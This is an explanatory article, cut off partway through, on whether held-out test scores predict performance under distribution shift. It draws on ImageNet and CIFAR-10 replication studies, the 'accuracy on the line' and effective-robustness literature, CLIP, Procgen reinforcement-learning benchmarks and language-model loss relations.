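# Whether in-distribution generalization predicts out-of-distribution performance in supervised and reinforcement learning

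## Held-out tests, shifted tests and what it means for one to predict the other

In machine learning, generalization is the ability of a trained system to do well on cases outside its training data. Researchers usually measure it with a held-out test, in which they set aside some examples before training and score the system on them afterwards. These examples come from the same source as the training data, but people often use the system on data from a different source. For example, they may use a wildlife photo classifier in a forest with different cameras, or run a robot controller trained in simulation on a physical robot. The question is whether a better score on the held-out test predicts a better score after such a change.

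In supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labeled with the correct answer, researchers have compared scores on held-out and shifted tests across thousands of models. There are far fewer such comparisons in reinforcement learning (RL), where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and some results that look like comparisons of this kind concern only the held-out test.

### Two tests for a classifier

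A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph. The usual theory treats the examples as draws from a distribution D, which fixes how often each sort of photograph and label appears. Developers train the classifier on one sample from D and measure its accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, on a second sample from D. This is the in-distribution (ID) score. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the same classifier's accuracy, without further training, on a sample from a different distribution D′. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses these definitions to compare more than 3,000 trained models. In one of its tasks, the classifier named the animal in camera-trap photographs, and the OOD photographs came from cameras absent from the training data, with other angles, lighting and backgrounds.

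A large held-out sample gives a precise estimate of the ID score. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval on accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) noted in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* But that interval applies only to further samples from D, and D is hard to hold fixed. Recht and colleagues built a second test set for ImageNet, the photograph collection central to image classification in the 2010s, by repeating the original procedure, using the same photo-sharing site, similar upload dates and the same instructions to the people who checked the labels. Accuracy still fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, which they attributed to slightly harder images, so the new test set came from a D′ despite their attempt to sample from D.

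### Two tests for an agent

At each step, an RL agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, chooses an action and collects a reward, which may be zero. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability for a given observation. Its return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

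For years the standard benchmarks, Atari games and simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, had no held-out test at all: researchers trained and scored an agent in the very same environment. A held-out test needs a family of environments. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a family as a contextual Markov decision process. A context c, which stays fixed during an episode, settles everything about the environment except the list of available actions. The score of a policy π is its expected return over contexts:

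$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\text{return of } \pi \text{ in the environment with context } c\right]$$

An ID test draws new contexts from p(c), the distribution that supplied the training contexts. An OOD test changes p(c). Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulator with adjustable friction and gravity. Suppose training varies each between 0.5 and 1 while holding the other at 1. A test that draws a new friction value from this range, with gravity at 1, is ID. A test with both at 0.5 is OOD because training never combined those values, and so is a test with friction at 0.2, which is outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard RL policy to generalize correctly to values outside that range.

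In many game benchmarks, the context is just a random seed. *DiscoGen* (2026) defines procedural generation as creating levels automatically from rules instead of designing each one by hand. A level generator is a program that does this by turning a seed into a level, and the same seed always yields the same level.

### Why held-out levels are an ID test

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a widely used suite of 16 small arcade-style games. In every game, the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image and chooses among 15 actions. A generator determines each level's layout, artwork, and placement of objects and enemies. The protocol for measuring generalization is to train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on the generator's full range. The paper recommends 500 training levels at the hard setting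 and 200 at the easy one, which needs about an eighth of the computing resources. Researchers still follow this protocol. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses seeds 0 to 199 for training and an unlimited stream of levels from seed 200 upwards for testing.

Procgen's training levels and unseen test levels are two samples of the same generator's output, and the generator does not change between seed 199 and seed 200. Held-out levels therefore correspond to held-out photographs from the old cameras. Kirk and colleagues classify Procgen in the same way. If anything, the match between training and test sources is closer than for ImageNet, because the source is code that anyone can rerun unaltered. *Imagined Autocurricula*, a 2025 paper on training agents inside learned simulations, describes the Procgen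 test as unseen levels "with the same underlying mechanics".

An OOD test requires changing the level generator. In CoinRun, one of the 16 games, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that ignores the coin and simply runs right could pass the held-out levels. Only a generator that puts coins elsewhere would expose this. Researchers can choose how many levels the agent trains on, but they cannot use seeds to specify more enemies or a different goal position without editing the program. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue that future benchmarks should combine random generation with factors that the experimenter controls.

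### Overfitting without any shift

Held-out levels can be hard even without a distribution shift. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built CoinRun, which later became part of Procgen, to find out how many training levels an agent needs. They trained agents for 256 million steps each, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, and repeated everything five times with new training sets. They used a small three-layer network from earlier Atari work and a larger, deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, so the scores below are percentages of levels solved.

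| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, held-out levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues found that agents with the small network overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and still overfitted somewhat at 16,000. Agents trained on 100 levels had the best training score and the worst held-out score. The larger network did much better with the same number of levels. Across all of Procgen a year later, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and held-out scores. Training sets of 200 or 500 levels are therefore deliberately too small to close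 that gap, and a poor Procgen score normally reflects too few training levels rather than a distribution shift.

The usual measure of that shortfall is the generalization gap:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R_{\text{training levels}}(\pi) - R_{\text{held-out levels}}(\pi)$$

For the small network, the gap shrinks from about 33 points at 100 levels to under 2 at 16,000. The gap is hard to interpret alone, because an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore recommends reporting a random agent's return on the same levels next to the gap. After 25 million training steps in the game Heist, Keshari's agents averaged 6.94 on their 200 training levels, where random play earned 3.54. On held-out levels they averaged 3.00 and random play earned 3.15, so their training gave them no measurable advantage there.

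Also, the gap compares training performance with ID performance, not ID performance with OOD performance. An agent trained on unlimited levels has almost no gap, but it could still score well or badly on levels from another generator.

### Four meanings of "predict"

The statement that ID performance predicts OOD performance can mean any of four things. The first is that a new model's OOD score can be computed from its ID score, using a rule fitted to other models. The second is that the better of two methods on the ID test is also the better one on the OOD test. The third is that whatever raises a method's ID score also raises its OOD score. The fourth is that the two scores are equal, so a model that scores 90% on the held-out test will also score 90% in deployment.

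Invented numbers show how little equality has to do with the rest. Suppose four classifiers score as follows.

| Classifier | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| B | 85% | 58% | 27 points |
| C | 90% | 66% | 24 points |
| D | 95% | 74% | 21 points |

Here OOD accuracy is exactly 1.6 times ID accuracy minus 78 points, so a fifth classifier with 88% on the ID test should get 62.8% on the OOD test. The four classifiers rank in the same order on both tests, so someone choosing among them could skip the OOD test. But even the best classifier, D, drops 21 points, from 95% to 74%, so its ID accuracy would badly mislead someone who needs 90% accuracy in the field.

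One of the other claims can also hold while another fails. If OOD accuracy were always 130 points minus ID accuracy, it could be calculated exactly from ID accuracy, but the ranking would be reversed. If the four OOD scores were 50, 51, 73 and 74, the ranking would hold, but a straight line through the first two classifiers would miss the third by 21 points. A comparison of finished methods may also not show whether a change that improves a method's ID score improves its OOD score. For example, method P might score 80 on the ID test and 60 on the OOD test, while Q scores 90 and 70. If longer training then changed Q's scores to 92 and 65, Q would still lead P on both tests, even though the training had lowered its OOD score.

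Recht and colleagues' ImageNet data come close to the invented table. Their fitted rule was

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2 \text{ points}$$

For ResNet-152, a standard network that scored 78.3% on the original test, the rule predicts 66.7% on the new test, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. The model ranked 21st on both tests. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both. Because the slope exceeds 1, gains on the original test corresponded to slightly larger gains on the new one. However, every model listed scored more than ten points lower on the new test.

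Older mathematical theory mostly addresses equality. Its typical result is a bound,

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

where f is the classifier and d is some measure of distance between the two distributions. When d is small the two accuracies must be close. When d is large the bound permits almost any relation between them, including the very regular one in Recht and colleagues' data, but gives no reason to expect it.

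When choosing between methods, their ranking matters most, and rankings seem to hold up better across datasets than accuracies do. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls model rankings the field's main scientific export because accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) draws the same contrast between rankings and accuracies for classical benchmarks. The essay also warns that when newer benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, adding weak models can change the order of the top ones.

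### One dot per model

To examine the relation, researchers train many models on the same source, score each on both tests and draw a scatter plot. Each model is one dot, with its ID score on the horizontal axis and its OOD score on the vertical axis. If the two scores were always equal, every dot would lie on the diagonal. The dots form a thin band, which can lie anywhere on the plot, when the OOD score can be calculated from the ID score. Miller and colleagues, whose plots gave "accuracy on the line" its name, varied the type of model, its settings, the amount of training data and the length of training. They did not average over repeated runs.

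Miller and colleagues also plotted accuracies on a probit scale. Accuracy must lie between 0 and 100%, but a straight line on ordinary axes eventually predicts values outside that range. For example, the rule from the invented table gives a classifier with 45% ID accuracy an OOD accuracy of minus 6%. The probit scale removes these limits by replacing each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 97.7% becomes 2. A few percentage points near 100% therefore take up as much space as many points in the middle, which fits the intuition that going from 97% to 99% is a substantial improvement. Miller and colleagues found that their lines were substantially straighter on this scale.

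The plot can then be summarized by R² or by a rank correlation. R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that a straight line accounts for. It is 1 when every dot is on the line and 0 when the line explains none of the variation. It can be just as high for a falling line as for a rising one, so the sign of the slope matters too. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models on the two tests, and ranges from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. Kendall's version is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If classifiers C and D in the invented table changed places on the OOD test, five of the six pairs would still agree and Kendall's version would give 0.67. Spearman's version, an ordinary correlation between the ranks, would give 0.8, so figures from the two are not interchangeable.

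Both numbers depend heavily on which models are in the plot. If the models range from very weak to very strong, R² will be high largely because the range is so wide. Among the top models, whose accuracies are close together, the relationship can be much less clear. In the ImageNet replication, the model that ranked first on the original test, at 82.9%, came third on the new test, and the model that ranked fourth, at 82.5%, came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new test after rounding. The confidence intervals overlap, so original accuracy predicts new accuracy well across all the models but hardly helps in picking the best of the top group.

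### What is harder in reinforcement learning

Accuracy always runs from 0 to 100%. Returns have no such common range. At Procgen's easy setting, Cobbe and colleagues put the useful range at 5 to 10 for CoinRun, 2.5 to 64 for the shooting game StarPilot and −1.5 to 32.4 for FruitBot. To average across games they rescale each return R:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

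The lower constant is the score of an agent that trained without seeing the screen. The upper constant is the highest attainable reward where that could be worked out, but for StarPilot and FruitBot it is the score from a very long training run, which a better agent could exceed. A probit scale makes sense for a success rate, such as the share of CoinRun levels solved, but has no direct meaning for an open-ended return. A shift can also change how much reward is available, so a drop in return does not necessarily mean the agent played worse. Rank correlation avoids the scaling problem because it uses only the order of the agents within each test.

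Getting that order right takes many runs, because two runs of one algorithm with different random seeds can end with quite different scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and concluded that a reliable median score took some 50 to 100 runs, when three to ten were normal practice. On Procgen they took pairs of algorithms where one had supposedly improved on the other, and estimated the chance that it would win on a randomly chosen game. For a number of pairs the chance was only 50 to 70%, even though these were comparisons on an ID test. If the ID order is this uncertain, the OOD order cannot be expected to match it, and a weak correlation in an RL study may come from noise as easily as from a real lack of connection. More runs would help, but they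 take a lot of compute. By Cobbe and colleagues' figure of 24 GPU-hours for one run on one hard game, ten runs on all 16 games come to 3,840 GPU-hours for a single algorithm.

The choice of test levels adds noise. Keshari compared two network designs on Heist three times, using the same trained agents but a new random draw of levels each time, and got p-values between 0.028 and 0.27 for the difference in held-out return. How the agent picks its actions matters even more. The tester can either sample actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. In the game Miner, the same agents averaged 5.93 on held-out levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely action, while random play averaged 1.17. Of the twelve published Procgen codebases Keshari looked at, eleven run held-out tests. All eleven sample actions for this kind of agent, nine of them without setting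 this explicitly in the test code. An ID score and an OOD score are comparable only if both use the same method.

Another problem arises when scores approach a test's maximum, because the differences between models can become smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In the CoinRun experiment, the larger network solved 97.3% of held-out levels after training on 8,000 levels, 97.5% after 12,000 and 97.8% after 16,000, while repeated runs varied by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point. This ID test therefore cannot rank the three trained networks. On a scatter plot of OOD against ID scores, they would have almost the same ID score, even though their OOD scores might differ widely under a different level generator.

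## The straight-line pattern in supervised learning

ID and OOD scores are easier to compare in image classification than in RL, because researchers can download hundreds of already-trained classifiers and run each on a new test set. Researchers first found the straight-line pattern in image classification, while studying a different question.

### Rebuilt test sets

By 2018, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning classifiers against the same test images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. This might have favored methods that suited those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) by assembling a new CIFAR-10 test set. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points across a broad range of networks, but it fell less for the more recent and more accurate networks, which were the product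 of the most tuning.

A year later Recht and colleagues added ImageNet and split the change in a classifier's error rate into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test images, and D and D′ are the distributions behind them. L_S − L_D reflects tuning to the old images, L_D − L_D′ reflects the distribution shift, and L_D′ − L_S′ reflects chance in the draw of the new images, which is too small to explain the drop. Nobody can separate tuning from shift for a single model, but the two leave different traces across many models. If tuning had inflated the scores, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more. On CIFAR-10 the fitted rule was

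$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{original accuracy} - 72.7 \text{ points}$$

with a steeper slope than the 1.11 for ImageNet. Of the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's summary, none moved more than two places in the ranking. Recht and colleagues concluded that the shift caused most of the drop, although their method could not detect overfitting that cost every model the same amount.

They also made three versions of the new ImageNet test from one pool of photographs. The versions differed in how many of the paid checkers had agreed that a photograph showed its class. Average agreement was 73%, 85% and 93%, and average accuracy differed from the original test by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points respectively. In all three versions, the new accuracies closely followed a straight line when plotted against the original ones. Changing how the photographs were selected moved the line by about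 14 points but left it straight, and nobody could have predicted its height from the original test alone.

### From rebuilt tests to other shifts

A rebuilt test set is a very mild shift, and most of the models in these studies were convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. Miller and colleagues tested a wider range of shifts and models. Their models included nearest neighbors, which copies the label of the most similar training image, as well as logistic regression, random forests, convolutional networks and transformers. The table gives some of their results, with R² on the probit scale.

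| Training source | OOD test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with the same classes but images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Rendered household objects (estimating their pose) | Other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
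| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite result is the most informative for practice because a user of such software would face much the same shift. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018, and the OOD score is the accuracy in the world region where the model does worst. The ID score still predicted the OOD score closely. The prediction was much less accurate for wildlife models trained from scratch, where the line left almost half of the variation unexplained. Miller and colleagues also found no usable line for some shifts, such as tissue images from a new hospital and some kinds of added noise.

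Next, they varied one aspect of training at a time. For CIFAR-10 models, they changed model size, the optimizer and the strength of regularization, which limits overfitting. They also scored networks after every epoch, or pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of the images. Each change moved models along the existing line, with an R² of 0.99. The same held for CINIC-10, the fog images, the household objects and the satellite images. Within these limits, any change that raised the ID score also raised the OOD score by an amount predictable from the line.

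Miller and colleagues conjectured that for models trained in the usual way, by minimizing average error on CIFAR-10 alone, the line should predict accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 to within one percentage point. They proposed the same for the rebuilt ImageNet test and the satellite images, but left open which other shifts would qualify.

### Effective robustness

If a better ID score brings a better OOD score anyway, a gain in OOD accuracy does not show that a method copes better with the shift itself. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a classifier that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, yet it loses 14 points and the first only 5. To separate the two effects, they compare each model f with the trend of ordinary models:

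$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy x, and ρ is the effective robustness. A model on the line has a ρ of zero. On the probit scale the trend is

$$\beta(x) = \Phi\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(x) + b\right)$$

with a and b fitted to baseline models that have no special robustness training. Taori and colleagues used the very similar logit scale, ln(x/(1 − x)), and 78 baseline models.

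Two baselines from the ImageNet replication are enough to show the calculation. AlexNet scored 56.5% on the old test and 44.0% on the new one, and ResNet-152 scored 78.3% and 67.0%. On the probit scale these become the points (0.164, −0.151) and (0.782, 0.440), and the line through them has a slope a of about 0.955 and an intercept b of −0.307. NASNet-A-Large, a newer and more accurate network, scored 82.5% on the old test, which is 0.935 on the probit scale. The line predicts a new-test score of 0.955 × 0.935 − 0.307 = 0.586, or 72.1% after converting back. The network's measured accuracy was 72.2%, so its effective robustness is 0.1 percentage points.

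By contrast, CLIP scores well above the two-point line. It was trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text, and it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports an ImageNet accuracy of about 76.2% without any training on ImageNet's labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports a 6-point drop on the rebuilt test, so CLIP scored about 70% there. The line predicts 64.6%, so CLIP's effective robustness is between 5 and 6 points.

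A high ρ also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Miller and colleagues point out that a model rises above the line if it sometimes ignores the image and guesses. Suppose ResNet-152 answered at random half the time. With 1,000 classes, its accuracy would fall to about 39.2% on the old test and 33.6% on the new one. The line predicts 28.5% on the new test for a model with that accuracy on the old one, so the network would have an effective robustness of 5 points, nearly as much as CLIP, even though its accuracy had halved on both tests.

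Taori and colleagues therefore report a second number, relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy of a modified model minus that of the original model. A model can have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. Adversarial training, for example, teaches a network to withstand small changes designed to fool it. On a test that uses the worst prediction among neighboring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points, so on average they were less accurate on this test than the ordinary ResNet-50.

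Across 204 ImageNet models, few techniques helped with natural shifts, meaning new photographs rather than digitally altered ones. Effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Among the more accurate models, the main ones above the line had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. A network trained on 11,000 image classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. However, one trained on Google's collection of 300 million images scored −0.23. Taori and colleagues also trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second, and found that accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. Evidently, more data alone does not raise a model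 above the line.

### What moves a model off the line

Developers often pretrain a model on one large dataset, then either fine-tune it by training it further on examples of a particular task or use it zero-shot, with no such examples. Fine-tuning and zero-shot use affect the line differently.

Miller and colleagues could test this directly because the CIFAR-10 classes also occur in ImageNet. They ran ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 images and restricted the answers to the relevant classes. These zero-shot classifiers formed a separate line, closer to equal scores on the two tests. Since they had not trained on CIFAR-10, this suggests that part of the usual drop comes from learning patterns specific to its training images. They still scored lower on the new images, which were probably also harder for them. Pretrained models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 returned to the ordinary line, with higher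 scores on both tests. The same happened with satellite images, but on the wildlife photos fine-tuned models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with unfamiliar camera traps but are of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

Higher ID accuracy did not predict higher average OOD accuracy when CLIP was adapted to ImageNet. Before that, the zero-shot models had narrowed the gap between ImageNet accuracy and OOD accuracy by up to 75% on seven natural shifts. The CLIP team then fit a linear classifier to the best model's features, using ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, as much as the field had gained in roughly three years, while average OOD accuracy fell slightly. OOD accuracy rose on the rebuilt ImageNet test but fell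 by 4.7 points on artistic renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet (everyday objects photographed at unusual angles and against random backgrounds) and 2.8 on sketches. In Miller and colleagues' models, by contrast, longer training and more data had raised both ID and OOD accuracy.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked pretrained image classifiers epoch by epoch during fine-tuning. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then fell. OOD accuracy kept rising during the decline, but by less than the line predicted from the gain in ID accuracy. By the end of fine-tuning, effective robustness had disappeared on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but some remained on ObjectNet and the artistic renditions. Networks trained from random weights never rose significantly above the line. Larger and more diverse pretraining data raised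 the peak, and models near the peak correctly classified about 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to combine high effective robustness with high ID accuracy, but none worked.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) later reported that fine-tuning also need not erase the whole advantage, since CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet kept a smaller but still significant effective robustness over five natural shifts. The fine-tuning method also affects the OOD score itself. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven methods across six image domains. Fitting only a final linear layer, as the CLIP team did, gave the lowest average OOD robustness (61%), and updating the whole network gave the highest (73%). These averages don't measure distance from a line, so they don't show whether full fine-tuning preserves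 effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues tested which of several differences between CLIP and earlier classifiers made CLIP more robust. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. A CLIP model trained on these photographs and texts followed roughly the same line as classifiers trained with ordinary labels, so learning from language had not made it more robust. They then pretrained a network without any language model on the images alone from YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images, and fine-tuned it on labels obtained by searching the captions for class names. Its accuracy was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on the same data. They concluded that the more diverse training images caused almost all of CLIP's robustness.

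This fits the earlier finding about random fractions of ImageNet. Training on more images from the same source moves a model along the line, while training on images from a different, more varied source can put it on another line. Diversity does not always help, though. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled exactly which visual domains and object classes CLIP trained on. A wider mix of domains improved generalization, but adding some images from a domain did not always help CLIP recognize unseen classes in that domain, and CLIP failed altogether on certain domains.

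### Which test counts as in-distribution

The effective robustness figures for CLIP use ImageNet as the ID test, although CLIP did not train on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of ID test can determine which models look more robust. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC-15M, and tested all of them on the rebuilt ImageNet test. The YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models when it showed accuracy on held-out YFCC images. Each group looked robust when the test treated as ID came from the other group's training source, because its models scored lower on that test than on the one from their own source.

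Shi and colleagues proposed to predict OOD accuracy from both ID scores at once:

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\left(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\right)$$

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID tests, the weights and b come from the fit, and expit reverses the logit. The line becomes a plane. They applied it to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million captioned images from the web collection LAION, or on mixtures of the two.

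| | ImageNet as the only ID test | Both ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| R² on artistic renditions | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| R² on sketches | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| Average effective robustness of LAION models | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |
| Average effective robustness of ImageNet models | −5.05 points | −0.02 points |

On sketches and renditions, ImageNet accuracy alone was a poor predictor for this mixed group of models, and adding a second ID test restored most of the lost predictive accuracy. For CLIP models that Shi and colleagues had downloaded and left out of the fit, effective robustness on renditions fell from 39.8 points to 7.5. CLIP's OOD accuracy is unchanged, but the explanation becomes that ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of models trained on CLIP's data, rather than that CLIP transfers unusually well. The method needs a held-out sample from every model's training source, which outsiders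 cannot obtain when a company keeps its training data private.

When a model is trained on much of the web, a supposedly OOD test may resemble part of its training data. ImageNet consists mostly of natural photographs, so sketches, paintings and other renditions are a real shift for a classifier trained on it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of LAION consists of renditions. The researchers labeled 19,000 of its images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers on most of these labels and applied them to a version with 200 million images. At least 7.9% of the images, or some 16 million, were renditions, against at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that it still performed well, but at least 6.4% of that cleaned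 dataset were still renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions, which shows that much of CLIP's apparent OOD performance on them had come from training on similar images.

By contrast, CLIP did poorly on a simple task that its web data hardly covered. Zero-shot CLIP reached 88% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is lower than logistic regression on the raw pixels. The CLIP team found almost no similar images in the pretraining data. A 2025 conference paper, *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, sorted the images in a standard set of OOD benchmarks by how well the pretrained model already matched each image to its class name. Recent methods excelled on the well-matched images, but every method tested struggled on the rest. For pretrained models, a test's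 distance from the fine-tuning data may matter less than how well pretraining covered the test's content.

### Language models and other recent tests

Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and researchers usually track their loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked whether loss on one dataset predicts loss on another. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved states of models during training, and fitted the relation

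$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

L_x and L_y are a model's losses on the two datasets, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that training on the given data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Subtracting E_x and E_y from the respective losses and taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope κ.

The relation fitted well across nearly all the setups, though it sometimes fitted poorly early in training, when losses are high. Changing the pretraining text shifted the curve substantially. Switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which has a quite different architecture, made very little difference. Changing the model's size, the optimizer settings or the length of text it could process at once also had very little effect. This matches the results for images, where the source of the training data determines which line a model falls on and most other choices only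 change its position along that line. If two models train on the same text and reach the same loss, their losses on other tasks should also be close.

However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no clean pairs of ID and OOD tests. They compared general web text with nine question-answering benchmarks, and the models they trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters, very few by 2026 standards. Loss can also follow a smooth curve even when the model's answers are useless. On one set of difficult science questions, the formula fitted the Mamba model's loss as well as it did on other tests, but the model never did better than chance.

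*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested accuracy more directly by systematically rewording benchmark questions. It concluded that benchmarks compare language models reasonably well but overestimate their absolute performance. The rebuilt ImageNet test had led to the same conclusion for image classifiers. Large drops also occur in models that handle both images and text. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 86.7% on the ID images, 74.9% on one OOD set and 58.9% on a harder one. These figures give the size of the drop but do not show whether models keep the same ranking.

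Evidence also suggests that another measure can help predict OOD performance when models have nearly the same accuracy. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how faithfully the intermediate steps of eight models relied on the images in three benchmarks. Among pairs whose accuracies were within one point, the model with better grounding lost 4 to 7% less under the shift. Grounding still predicted OOD results after controlling for accuracy, with a partial correlation of 0.68. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 24 data points come from only eight models, but the finding fits the ImageNet replication, where ID accuracy could not determine the order of the top models.

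A straight line can also fit well because many models fail in the same way. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained classifiers to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on people from other states. They used 4,615 model configurations, some with the original tables and others with numerical summaries of each row produced by a language model. With the summaries, many classifiers collapsed and gave everyone the same answer. Such a classifier's accuracy is the share of people in the test data for whom that answer is right, so all those that collapse to the same answer fall on a single point of the scatter plot. A clump at one point and a few working models elsewhere can produce a high R², even if ID accuracy is a poor guide to which of the working models will do best in another state.

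## Why a straight line forms

The older bounds on the difference between ID and OOD accuracy do not predict these lines. The best-known one, by Ben-David and colleagues, comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that train on one distribution and work on another. It applies to any classifier h from a given class H. In the form that *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) uses, with the symbols changed to match the terms used here, it is

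$$\epsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) \le \epsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda$$

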